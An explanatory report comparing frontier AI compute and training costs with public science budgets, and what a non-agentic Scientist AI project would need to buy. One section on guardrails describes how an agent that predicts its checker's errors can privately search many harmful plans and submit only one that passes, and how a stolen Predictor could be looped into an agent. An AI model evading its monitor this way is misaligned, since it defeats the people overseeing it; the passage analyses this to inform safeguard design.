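# Frontier AI costs compared with public science budgets

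## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, has become one of the most expensive kinds of research in the world. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. That is more than the US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research across most of science and engineering, had for all of fiscal 2026, which ended on the same day as that quarter, September 30. ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations* gives the foundation's budget as $8.75 billion.

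Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1.1. On a yearly basis, with Anthropic spending close to $40 billion, the ratio is about 4.5. Neither ratio can be used to plan a science project, because much of Anthropic's spending goes toward answering paying customers' requests.

Science ministries, research councils and philanthropic foundations need a better ratio because they may have to decide whether a public body could build a frontier-scale AI system that is not an agent. An agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as running code, sending email or buying things. Non-agentic AI is built to explain and predict, without goals of its own or the ability to act in the world. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, a system that would give probabilities for statements about the world. The Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed it and founded a nonprofit,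 LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

Whether a public body could afford such a project depends on the share of its budget the project would take and how fast that share grows. A ministry can fund a project that takes 2% of its science budget by postponing something else, but for one that takes 50% it needs new money or other countries to share the cost. Foundations face a further problem because they often give a fixed sum, which may cover a project today but only a fraction of the same project two years later.

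### How developers make a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Before building a large model, researchers run experiments in which they train many smaller ones to find out which designs, data mixtures and settings work. They discard much of what these experiments produce.

The next step is the training run, the single computation that produces the model. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the model on worked examples and on tasks with answers that a program can check. Training uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays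 for them even if the model performs worse than hoped.

Inference is running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to answer requests. A developer pays for the training run once, however many people use the model, but the total cost of inference rises with each request.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

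training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Passing a token through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Training takes another four operations per parameter, to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with that model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, not counting the compute used to read the question. Thirty billion such answers use as much compute as the training run, and a service that handles a billion requests a day produces that many in a month. A company with many customers can therefore spend heavily on compute without training anything new.

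People also use the word "compute" for the chips themselves. Chips differ a great deal in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million of these units.

Developers buy so much compute because using more of it has, so far, reliably produced better models. A bigger model has more parameters for storing patterns, and a longer training run gives it more examples to learn from. Prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as compute grows. Models have also improved at mathematics and programming as they have become better at predicting text, though no theory guaranteed this in advance. Epoch AI finds that training with more compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance", and that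 training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year. Better chips account for most of the difference, since a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

Anthropic similarly told prospective investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to build and run its best models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

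A model's performance depends on software efficiency as well as compute. Software improves over time, so a latecomer can usually match an old model for less than the original developer paid. This helps a public project that only needs to match last year's models. It helps less if the project has to keep up with the frontier, because frontier companies use the same savings to train larger models.

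### Capital cost and yearly cost

Most science budgets are yearly sums, but much of the spending on AI is capital cost, meaning one-time spending on land, buildings, power equipment and chips. Comparing the two without first converting them to the same basis can make the answer wrong by a factor of ten or more, in either direction.

Take an invented research fund with $200 million a year. It buys a small computing hall for $100 million and then pays $8 million a year for electricity, repairs and staff. A critic announces that the hall eats half the fund's budget. A year later a defender points out, just as truthfully, that it costs 4%. The useful figure is the annualized cost, which spreads the purchase over the life of the equipment, adds the cost of finance, and then adds the yearly running costs:

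annualized cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) + O

Here K is the capital cost, r the yearly interest rate, n the life of the equipment in years and O the yearly running cost. The first term is the formula banks use to set equal yearly payments on a loan. With interest at 5% and a life of five years, the hall costs $23.1 million a year in capital and $31.1 million in total, or about 16% of the fund's budget. If the chips are out of date after three years, the total rises to $44.7 million, or 22%. The assumed life of the equipment therefore needs to be checked as carefully as the purchase price.

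Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The upfront cost is more than four times the National Science Foundation's yearly budget, and the yearly operating cost is about a tenth of that budget. Neither figure is the data center's full yearly cost, which includes the operating cost and a share of the upfront cost.

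Renting removes part of the problem, because the rent includes the chip owner's capital cost. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, so its quarterly bills can be treated as a running cost and compared with a yearly budget. But the price of rented compute depends heavily on the length of the contract. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. A public project that wanted chips for a single training run would face these higher short-term prices.

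### Announced money and spent money

A hypothetical government announces $1 billion for AI over ten years. Of that, $300 million is for existing programs that have been renamed, and $400 million is supposed to come from companies that have not signed anything. Parliament approves $40 million for the first year, and the ministry spends $25 million of it. Comparing the $1 billion with a laboratory's yearly budget would overstate the program's first-year spending by a factor of 40.

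Anthropic's own figures show how far a company's total commitments can exceed what it owes in a single year. By its amended prospectus of November 2026, the company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, which equals roughly a hundred years of National Science Foundation budgets. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion (including that first year) before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion belongs to arrangements that carry termination rights or have conditions to meet before they start.

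The commitments still matter, because some of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. EconoTimes also reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments, not included in the total, under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. Announced plans also sometimes get funded. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* later traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing to that buildout. Borrowed money has still not been spent until the builder constructs the facilities and takes delivery of the chips.

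Public budgets go through similar stages under different names. The president requests a sum, Congress enacts an appropriation, and the agency spends it. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half, so AI would look more than twice as large compared with the request as it does compared with the appropriation. The $8.75 billion is the appropriation, and Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* lists the foundation among the agencies whose regular funding for the year Congress has enacted. Some appropriated money can still go unspent. AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* notes that in the previous fiscal year the administration declined to spend $234 million that Congress had allocated for the foundation's major equipment and facilities. That is a small error compared with the ones above,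 and appropriations are public, comparable from year to year and available early, so they are the sensible figure to compare with what a company has actually spent.

### Research compute and compute that serves customers

Research compute is compute spent on experiments and training. Most of the rest is used to serve users. A hypothetical company with a compute bill of $10 million might spend $3 million on experiments, $1 million on the final training run and $6 million on serving customers, who pay it $12 million. A public laboratory that wanted to build the same model would need $4 million of compute. If it then opened the model to a tenth as many users, it would need another $600,000. The company's full $10 million bill is more than twice the cost of building the model, and quoting it as the model's price also leaves out the income that pays for serving customers.

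Using projections reported by the news outlet The Information, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's costs in 2025 were $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Research therefore accounted for roughly 60% of compute spending. If that share held in the third quarter of 2026, research compute would come to about $6 billion, and the ratio to the National Science Foundation's yearly budget would fall from 1.1 to about 0.7. But the 2025 split is based on projections, and serving customers may well account for a larger share of compute spending now, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue has risen to twelve times its level of a year earlier.

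The more recent totals are hard to divide by purpose. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investor research firm, puts compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter at $9.863 billion and notes that this covers more than serving customers. Anthropic groups research, model development, customer demand and its staff's use of Claude together when describing what its compute investments support. Staff use is hard to classify because when a researcher has Claude write the code for an experiment, the chips are doing inference, but the purpose is research, and a public laboratory would have to pay for something similar.

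Accounting also differs between companies. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on their own platforms. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. The same kind of service therefore counted toward Anthropic's compute costs but not OpenAI's. A developer may also have no operational control over the chips used for these sales, and so be unable to move them to research when customer demand is low. Counting such chips as potential research capacity would overstate what a public rival has to match.

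### The order of the steps

The first step is to list what a non-agentic effort has to buy to compete at the frontier, which depends on whether it adapts existing models, trains its own or runs a full research program. The next is to price a single training run, a year of model development and a gigawatt data center, with the data center's capital cost converted to a yearly figure. Dividing yearly costs by the yearly budgets of the US science agencies and national laboratories, CERN and the European research programs gives the costs as shares of those budgets. The growth rates of costs and budgets are then used to project these shares over the coming years. Existing public and philanthropic AI projects provide a check on the estimates. The last step is to work out which projects a public science budget could pay for.

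## Deciding what a frontier-competitive non-agentic AI effort must buy

What a non-agentic effort has to buy depends on its design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides its proposed non-agentic system, Scientist AI, into two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a given question. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, and its training gives it no reason to prefer one outcome in the world to another.

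### How Scientist AI reaches a probability

The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

weight of a theory ∝ prior probability × probability of the data if the theory is true

The prior favors short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. To become equally probable, it must make the observed data 1,024 times more likely than its rival does. The inference machine averages the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its probability given the data. If two theories of similar length explain a patient's symptoms equally well, and a drug is harmless under one and deadly under the other, the estimated risk of death is about one half. A system that picked a single theory might call the drug safe.

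There are far too many theories for exact averaging, so neural networks approximate it. In LawZero's newer version, from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a network called the Predictor gives the probabilities. Another, the Explainer, suggests statements that could help explain the matter in question. The Predictor can answer at once or average over the explanations. In a well-trained Predictor both routes give the same answer, as *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of probability judgments in language models, points out. This is the law of total probability:

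P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the statement, and the sum runs over the possible explanations z. If heavy rain has a 20% chance, and a river floods with 50% probability after heavy rain and 5% otherwise, the chance of a flood is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. If a Predictor gives those probabilities but directly answers 30%, at least one of its estimates is wrong, and training penalizes the mismatch.

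The training data differ too. An ordinary language model learns to continue text regardless of who wrote it or why. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes sorting the Predictor's data before training. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim, with who made it, where and when, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating the people in its training data, including their goals and deceptions.

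A guardrail determines whether the system releases an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before the system releases that number, the Predictor also estimates the probability of harm if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. It estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user sees the number, which is far too high for a toxin, so the system withholds the answer.

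### What the design needs in data and compute

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues expected Scientist AI to need less real-world data than a language model. They reasoned that it takes less information to describe how the world works than to answer questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, while playing well takes a large neural network. A developer with the rules can generate as many practice games as compute allows. Similarly, the inference machine could train on examples generated by the world model, so its growth would be "only limited by computation, not by data".

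This moves the cost from data to compute. It also sets no upper limit on spending, because a larger network and more training should keep making the probabilities more accurate. The comparison with Go may be too favorable, because the rules of Go are already known, whereas the world model has to learn its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approaches of this kind have generally done worse when the rules must be learned, and that nobody, to their knowledge, had tried the newer inference methods at the scale of frontier models.

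In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor that closely approximates its target would keep all the information a language model needs to predict the next word, "with the same dataset and compute as standard LLMs" (large language models). They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested it. Still, when pricing a training run, it seems most sensible to assume the same compute as for a language model of similar ability, though the actual amount is more likely to be higher than lower.

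The 2026 design also rules out the most obvious saving, which is to download an open model and skip most of the training run. The Predictor does not start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned from unsorted text. Bengio and colleagues do see value in experiments that start this way.

Sorting the data takes extra compute that ordinary developers don't need. In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Having a model a tenth that size read the whole dataset and write out a sorted version of the same length uses about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7% of the training compute. If the sorting model has to be as large as the Predictor, the share rises to two-thirds. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't give a finished method, so either figure could be closer to the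 truth.

Averaging and checking raise the compute per answer. If the Explainer proposes 20 explanations of five statements each, the Predictor has to judge each explanation's five statements and then the answer in light of them, which makes 120 estimates instead of one. Averaging the two harm estimates in the same way would bring the total to 360. At 200 tokens per estimate, the 100-billion-parameter model would then use about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one guarded answer, about 70 times as much as for the 1,000-token answer in the earlier example. A million guarded answers a day would use nearly as much compute in a year as the training run did.

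This factor of 70 would barely affect a research institute with a few thousand questions a day, but it would matter to anyone checking every action of a popular commercial agent. The gap with current practice is smaller, because commercial models also often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

### Whether it has to match the frontier

The largest cost comes from the need for frontier-level ability. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a guardrail "must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards" so that the agent can't easily get around it. An agent that knows more about network security than its guardrail can propose a server change that looks like routine maintenance but opens a back door. If the argument is right, the cost also recurs, because the guardrail's owner has to pay for a better one every time companies release more capable agents.

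There is a decent case for a smaller system, because checking is often easier than doing. For example, a short program can verify a formal proof that only a very capable system could have found. A guardrail only has to judge whether an action would cause harm, and it can do this before the action happens. It can also refuse when in doubt, so a weaker checker that can detect when its judgment is unreliable will block more harmless actions, making it less convenient but not less safe. And if a bank lets an agent only issue refunds, the checker mainly needs to be able to assess refunds.

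A checker is much less effective against an agent that can predict its mistakes. If a checker wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that submits plans blindly will set off about a thousand alarms, on average, before one gets through, and its operators will have shut it down long before then. An agent that can predict the checker's responses can instead go through a thousand plans in private, with a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and submit only that one. This is easier for a more capable agent, or one with a copy of the checker to practice on.

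A small checker therefore looks adequate when the agent can do only a few kinds of things and its operators keep the checker out of the agent's reach. For a general agent with internet access, Bengio and colleagues have the stronger argument. Even then, the safeguard only has to match the agent at judging consequences, not at other tasks such as building software for a week without help. It can also use more compute on each decision than the agent did, which may make up for some difference in ability.

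Besides safeguards, Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers form hypotheses and choose experiments. They accept that systems specialized in one field might be enough for this, at least for now. A chemistry model a year behind the frontier can still be useful, since no opponent is looking for its errors. For research that needs broader thinking, they suggest distillation, which means training a small, cheap model on the outputs of a larger one, though somebody has to build the larger one first.

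### What it could drop from a frontier company's spending

Serving customers is the easiest expense to cut. Epoch AI estimates that inference made up about 28% of Anthropic's 2025 costs. A public project without a mass market could drop nearly all of that, keeping enough to serve its own researchers and run its checks. It would also drop sales, advertising, billing and most customer support.

Companies also use people's ratings of answers to train their models to be agreeable assistants, and they train them to finish long tasks on their own, such as building software. Bengio and colleagues exclude both kinds of training from their 2026 design because they forbid any training signal that rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Training for long tasks uses a lot of compute because the model must generate many long attempts to learn from. It is hard to say how much compute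 a project would save by leaving out both kinds, as companies rarely publish how they divide their training compute.

Some of that saving would disappear. To forecast what agents will do, a Predictor needs records of agents at work, which the project has to collect or generate. Bengio and colleagues leave database searches and simulations to ordinary software around the Predictor, and engineers have to write and audit that software. The project's researchers would presumably also want commercial coding agents to help with their experiments, as researchers at frontier companies have.

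Experiments are harder to cut and may well cost more than they do at a company. A company training its next language model can draw on years of its own results about what works at scale. For Scientist AI, much of this knowledge doesn't exist yet. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than frontier models. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia and called access to such resources essential to training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

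The safety case also needs experiments, because it depends on the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the data about equally well. To test this, Bengio and colleagues suggest training Predictors repeatedly from independent random starting points and searching the results for dangerous ones. The search could refute the claim by finding many, but it could not prove it. Nobody could afford to repeat a frontier-scale run dozens of times, so most of this testing would have to use small models.

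A non-agentic effort would also still have to pay research staff. For 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* attributes 29–49% of the development cost to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6% to energy. The proportions have probably shifted since, but a budget that covers only chips would leave out a large part of the cost.

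The lack of goals doesn't make security cheaper either. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. A thief with a copy of the Predictor could do this without any guardrail, so the project has to protect its model about as well as an AI company protects its own.

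Most of the savings are in the commercial part of a company's budget. Within research, the project saves on training for long tasks but pays extra for sorting data, averaging and testing, and there is no good evidence on whether the savings exceed the extra costs. A leading company's research compute is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a non-agentic competitor would need, without a discount for leaving out agency.

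### Four project sizes

LawZero does not appear to have published an itemized budget for a frontier-scale Scientist AI, and the 2026 design paper gives no cost figure. When the Canadian government agreed to support LawZero, it could not yet say how much money it was seeking in total, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. An estimate therefore has to start from what the project would have to buy, and this varies enough between kinds of project that a single total would be misleading.

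| Project | What it buys | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard project | Access to existing models that it can modify; compute for fine-tuning and for running checks; testers who try to fool the system; security; a small staff | A checker roughly as capable as the model it starts from |
| Single-run project | A sorted dataset; small trial runs; a large block of rented chips for one frontier-scale training run; testing; security; staff to prepare and supervise the run | One model near the frontier when it is finished, if the method works |
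| Full research program | A year of rented compute for experiments and training on a leading company's scale; research staff to match; data, testing and security | New methods and models that can keep up with the frontier while the money lasts |
| Program with its own data center | Everything in the full research program, plus land, buildings, power equipment and chips for a gigawatt-scale site, and people to run it | The same research, with control over the compute |

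The safeguard project corresponds to the short-term plan in the 2025 paper, in which Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate risks. Fine-tuning means further training on a much smaller set of examples, so the project avoids the cost of a frontier-scale run. The safety assurances are weaker because the original model has learned to imitate people and may have picked up some of their goals. The project also depends on someone else's model, and if companies won't let outsiders modify their best models, the researchers will have to settle for the best open one.

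Their long-term plan, training from scratch, needs at least a single-run project. This is risky while the method remains untested at scale, because one failed run could use up the money without producing a usable model. The trial runs reduce the risk but can't replace the research that would normally come first. The model would also age. Under the 2026 design, the system can look up newer documents, sort them the same way as the training data and give them to the Predictor with a question. This keeps its information current but doesn't retrain the Predictor, so matching more capable models released later would probably mean paying for another run.

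Only the two largest projects would stay competitive with the frontier. They need the same kind of spending every year, and the table shows a single year only to make budgets comparable. Once the last project's data center is running, its own chips replace rented ones, so adding a full year's rent to the site's annualized cost would count the same compute twice. Until then, the project has to pay for both, because researchers need rented chips during construction.

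## Estimating the cost of one training run

The largest purchase in a single-run project is the training run itself. Companies rarely publish what their runs cost, but the cost can be estimated from the total compute, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write the calculation as a single equation. It is easier to follow in two steps:

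chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%.

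### Grok 4 as a worked example

Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilization, it gets through about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At $2 an hour, the run therefore costs:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.42 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 350 million chip-hours

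350 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $700 million

With 100,000 chips, it would take almost five months.

Epoch AI's own cost estimate is lower, at $490 million. It uses nearly the same hourly price but only 246 million chip-hours. Epoch AI based that number on what was known about the resources used to train Grok 3, the previous model, and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from there. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours requires about 57% utilization, which is above the usual range. xAI may have done part of the training in a lower-precision number format, which H100s process faster. But the company's public statements are vague, so either the FLOP or the chip-hour estimate could be wrong.

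The table shows how the $700 million changes when one input varies and the others stay the same.

| Input | Low value | Cost | High value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 50% | $560 million | 30% | $940 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $530 million | $3.00 | $1.05 billion |
| Utilization and price together | 50%, $1.50 | $420 million | 30%, $3.00 | $1.4 billion |
| Total compute | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $230 million | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $2.1 billion |

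The price range is the one Denain and Wu use. The compute range is a factor of three in either direction, the 90% range Epoch AI gives for the most reliable estimates in its database. Compute is the most important input and the one companies are least willing to disclose.

### What a renter would pay now

Two dollars an hour was a fair price for an H100 when xAI trained Grok 4, but it is too low for a project that starts today. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as coding agents and video generation pushed up demand. Chips usually get cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive, and in 2025 most observers expected H100 prices to keep falling.

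EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Advertised prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay because most of the market uses privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. At $2.74 an hour, Grok 4's 350 million chip-hours would cost about $960 million.

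Newer chips would lower the cost. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists Nvidia's B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026, about 30% more than an H100, but the B200 has more than twice the H100's peak speed. At the same 40% utilization, the run would take about 155 million B200-hours and cost roughly $570 million.

The length of the contract can matter more than the hourly price. A project with a single training run needs a very large number of chips for a few months, but chip owners much prefer to rent them out for a year or more. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. If a project had to rent 100,000 H100s for a full year at $2.35 per chip-hour, it would pay about $2.1 billion and use the chips for the final run less than half the time. With the usual 25% prepayment, it would owe more than $500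 million before training began. It could use the remaining months for trial runs and testing, or sublet the chips, as some renters reportedly do. But a budget that multiplies chip-hours by the market price assumes that the project can rent chips for only as long as it needs them, which may not be possible.

### How analysts work out undisclosed compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, analysts can estimate the training compute by assuming six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token, so the estimate should count only the active parameters.

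If the developer discloses its hardware instead, analysts use the chip-hour formula in reverse to estimate the total computation. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI said that training the largest version took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

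When neither is public, analysts estimate compute from test scores. They fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, using models with known compute, then use the curves to infer the undisclosed model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI checked this method by hiding the true values for several models and estimating them from scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, with an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴. Such errors are hard to avoid because an unusually efficient developer gets scores that normally take much more compute.

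### Three ways to price the same run

Much of this approach comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers up to 45 models, by Epoch AI's count, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. Its main results use 41 models for a method that starts from hardware prices and 36 for one that starts from cloud rental prices. A third method, which adds the cost of experiments and staff, took much more work, and the paper applies it to only four models.

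The hardware method treats the developer as the owner of its chips. An owner still has the chips when the run ends, so the run costs only the value they lost in the meantime, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as fast as new chips improve, or about 28% a year. For a run much shorter than a year, this gives:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

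A 28% loss of value over a year is equivalent to a continuous annual rate of decline of 0.32, which is divided by 8,760 to get the hourly rate. If a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and is a year old when training begins, it is then worth about $29,000 and loses about $1.07 of value with each hour of training. Electricity adds perhaps 10 to 25 cents an hour, based on Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4.

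The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud provider's price, and on average its estimates were about twice as high as the hardware method's. The cloud price includes a profit and costs that the hardware method leaves out, such as the building, staff and loan interest. Cottier and colleagues prefer the hardware method for frontier models because the developers of these models mostly own their chips or have private deals below the listed price.

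Two models with known costs allow a rough test of the rental and hardware methods. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, implies that the final run cost $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the hardware method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an openly developed model partly funded by a public grant, the final run's share of the grant comes to about $1.2 million. The rental method gives $2 million and the hardware method a little under $1 million. Neither method is clearly more accurate on these two small models. The rental method is still the better choice for a public project that rents its chips, because it estimates what the project will actually pay.

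GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train by the hardware method, and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, cost $30 million. These were the two most expensive runs in the sample. Buying GPT-4's training hardware would have cost about $800 million, but the run used only a small part of the chips' useful life. Cottier and colleagues consider such estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four, or a factor of five for models that Google trained on its own chips.

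The development method adds the cost of everything that led up to the final run. For compute, Cottier and colleagues multiply the cost of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4 (median 2.2) to cover experiments, failed attempts, testing and fine-tuning. More recent company figures suggest that even 4 can be too low. For staff, they estimate how much of their time each contributor listed in a model's technical report gave, and assume a median compensation of $330,000 a year, including company shares.

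For GPT-4, this raises the hardware cost to $90 million. Hardware made up 47–64% of total development cost across the four models, which puts GPT-4's total at roughly $140 million to $190 million. Most of the rest was staff cost, estimated from a list of 284 contributors.

Gemini Ultra has the largest staff share of the four, at 49%. Its report lists 941 contributors. Cottier and colleagues assume that hundreds of them gave only about 1% of their time, but still suspect that their staff estimate is too high. The hardware was also unusually cheap because Google designs its own training chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each TPU cost Google about $5,000, while an Nvidia chip of similar performance would have sold for more than twice that. A public project can't buy chips at Google's price, so its hardware share would probably be closer to GPT-4's.

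Without company shares, staff costs fall to 19–33% of the total for these models. Public laboratories don't give staff shares, but they would be hiring from companies that do, so that range may be too low for them.

### Estimates for named models

Epoch AI has estimated training compute for some models released up to mid-2025. The table lists several of these estimates, and the one for Grok 4, alongside published costs where they exist. The last column applies the chip-hour formula to every model as if its developer had used H100s at 40% utilization and $2 an hour.

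| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Published cost | Cost by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $30 million |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $70 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | none | $53 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | a few tens of millions | $48 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | a little under $500 million | $90 million |
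| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | none | $650 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | none | $210 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | $700 million |

These estimates vary a lot in quality. Meta published the size and training data of Llama 3.1, so its compute is close to certain. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI bases its estimate mainly on the likely scale of Anthropic's other models and labels it speculative. The two costs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet agree, but this doesn't test the formula, because Epoch AI worked out the compute from Anthropic's remark about the cost. Willison (2025) reports that remark on his blog, along with Anthropic's warning that future models would be much bigger.

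Estimates of the same model's training cost can differ widely. GPT-4.5's test scores suggest 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $90 million by the formula. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, whose cost it rounds to $500 million. The higher figure seems more likely, because many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing for its size, and test scores understate the compute used to train a model that performs badly for its size.

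Good estimates for the leading models of 2026 don't seem to exist. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, July 2026) gives only the amount of computation for recent frontier training, around 10²⁶ operations. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time. As of July 2026, the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which is about what Grok 4 had already cost.

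Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest run. In late 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quoted the Epoch AI analyst Josh You as expecting no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A run of that size would have tied up at least 200,000 chips for months, and companies needed them for customers and experiments. Chips are less of an obstacle now. Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could match Grok 4's FLOP in about ten days at 40% utilization. In three months it could do more than nine times as much, if SpaceXAI used the whole site for one run. A public project that wants to match the best models of late 2026 should therefore treat $700 million as closer to a minimum than a midpoint. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost $1.4 billion at $2 an hour and $1.9 billion at October's price of $2.74.

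### Why reinforcement learning makes the estimates worse

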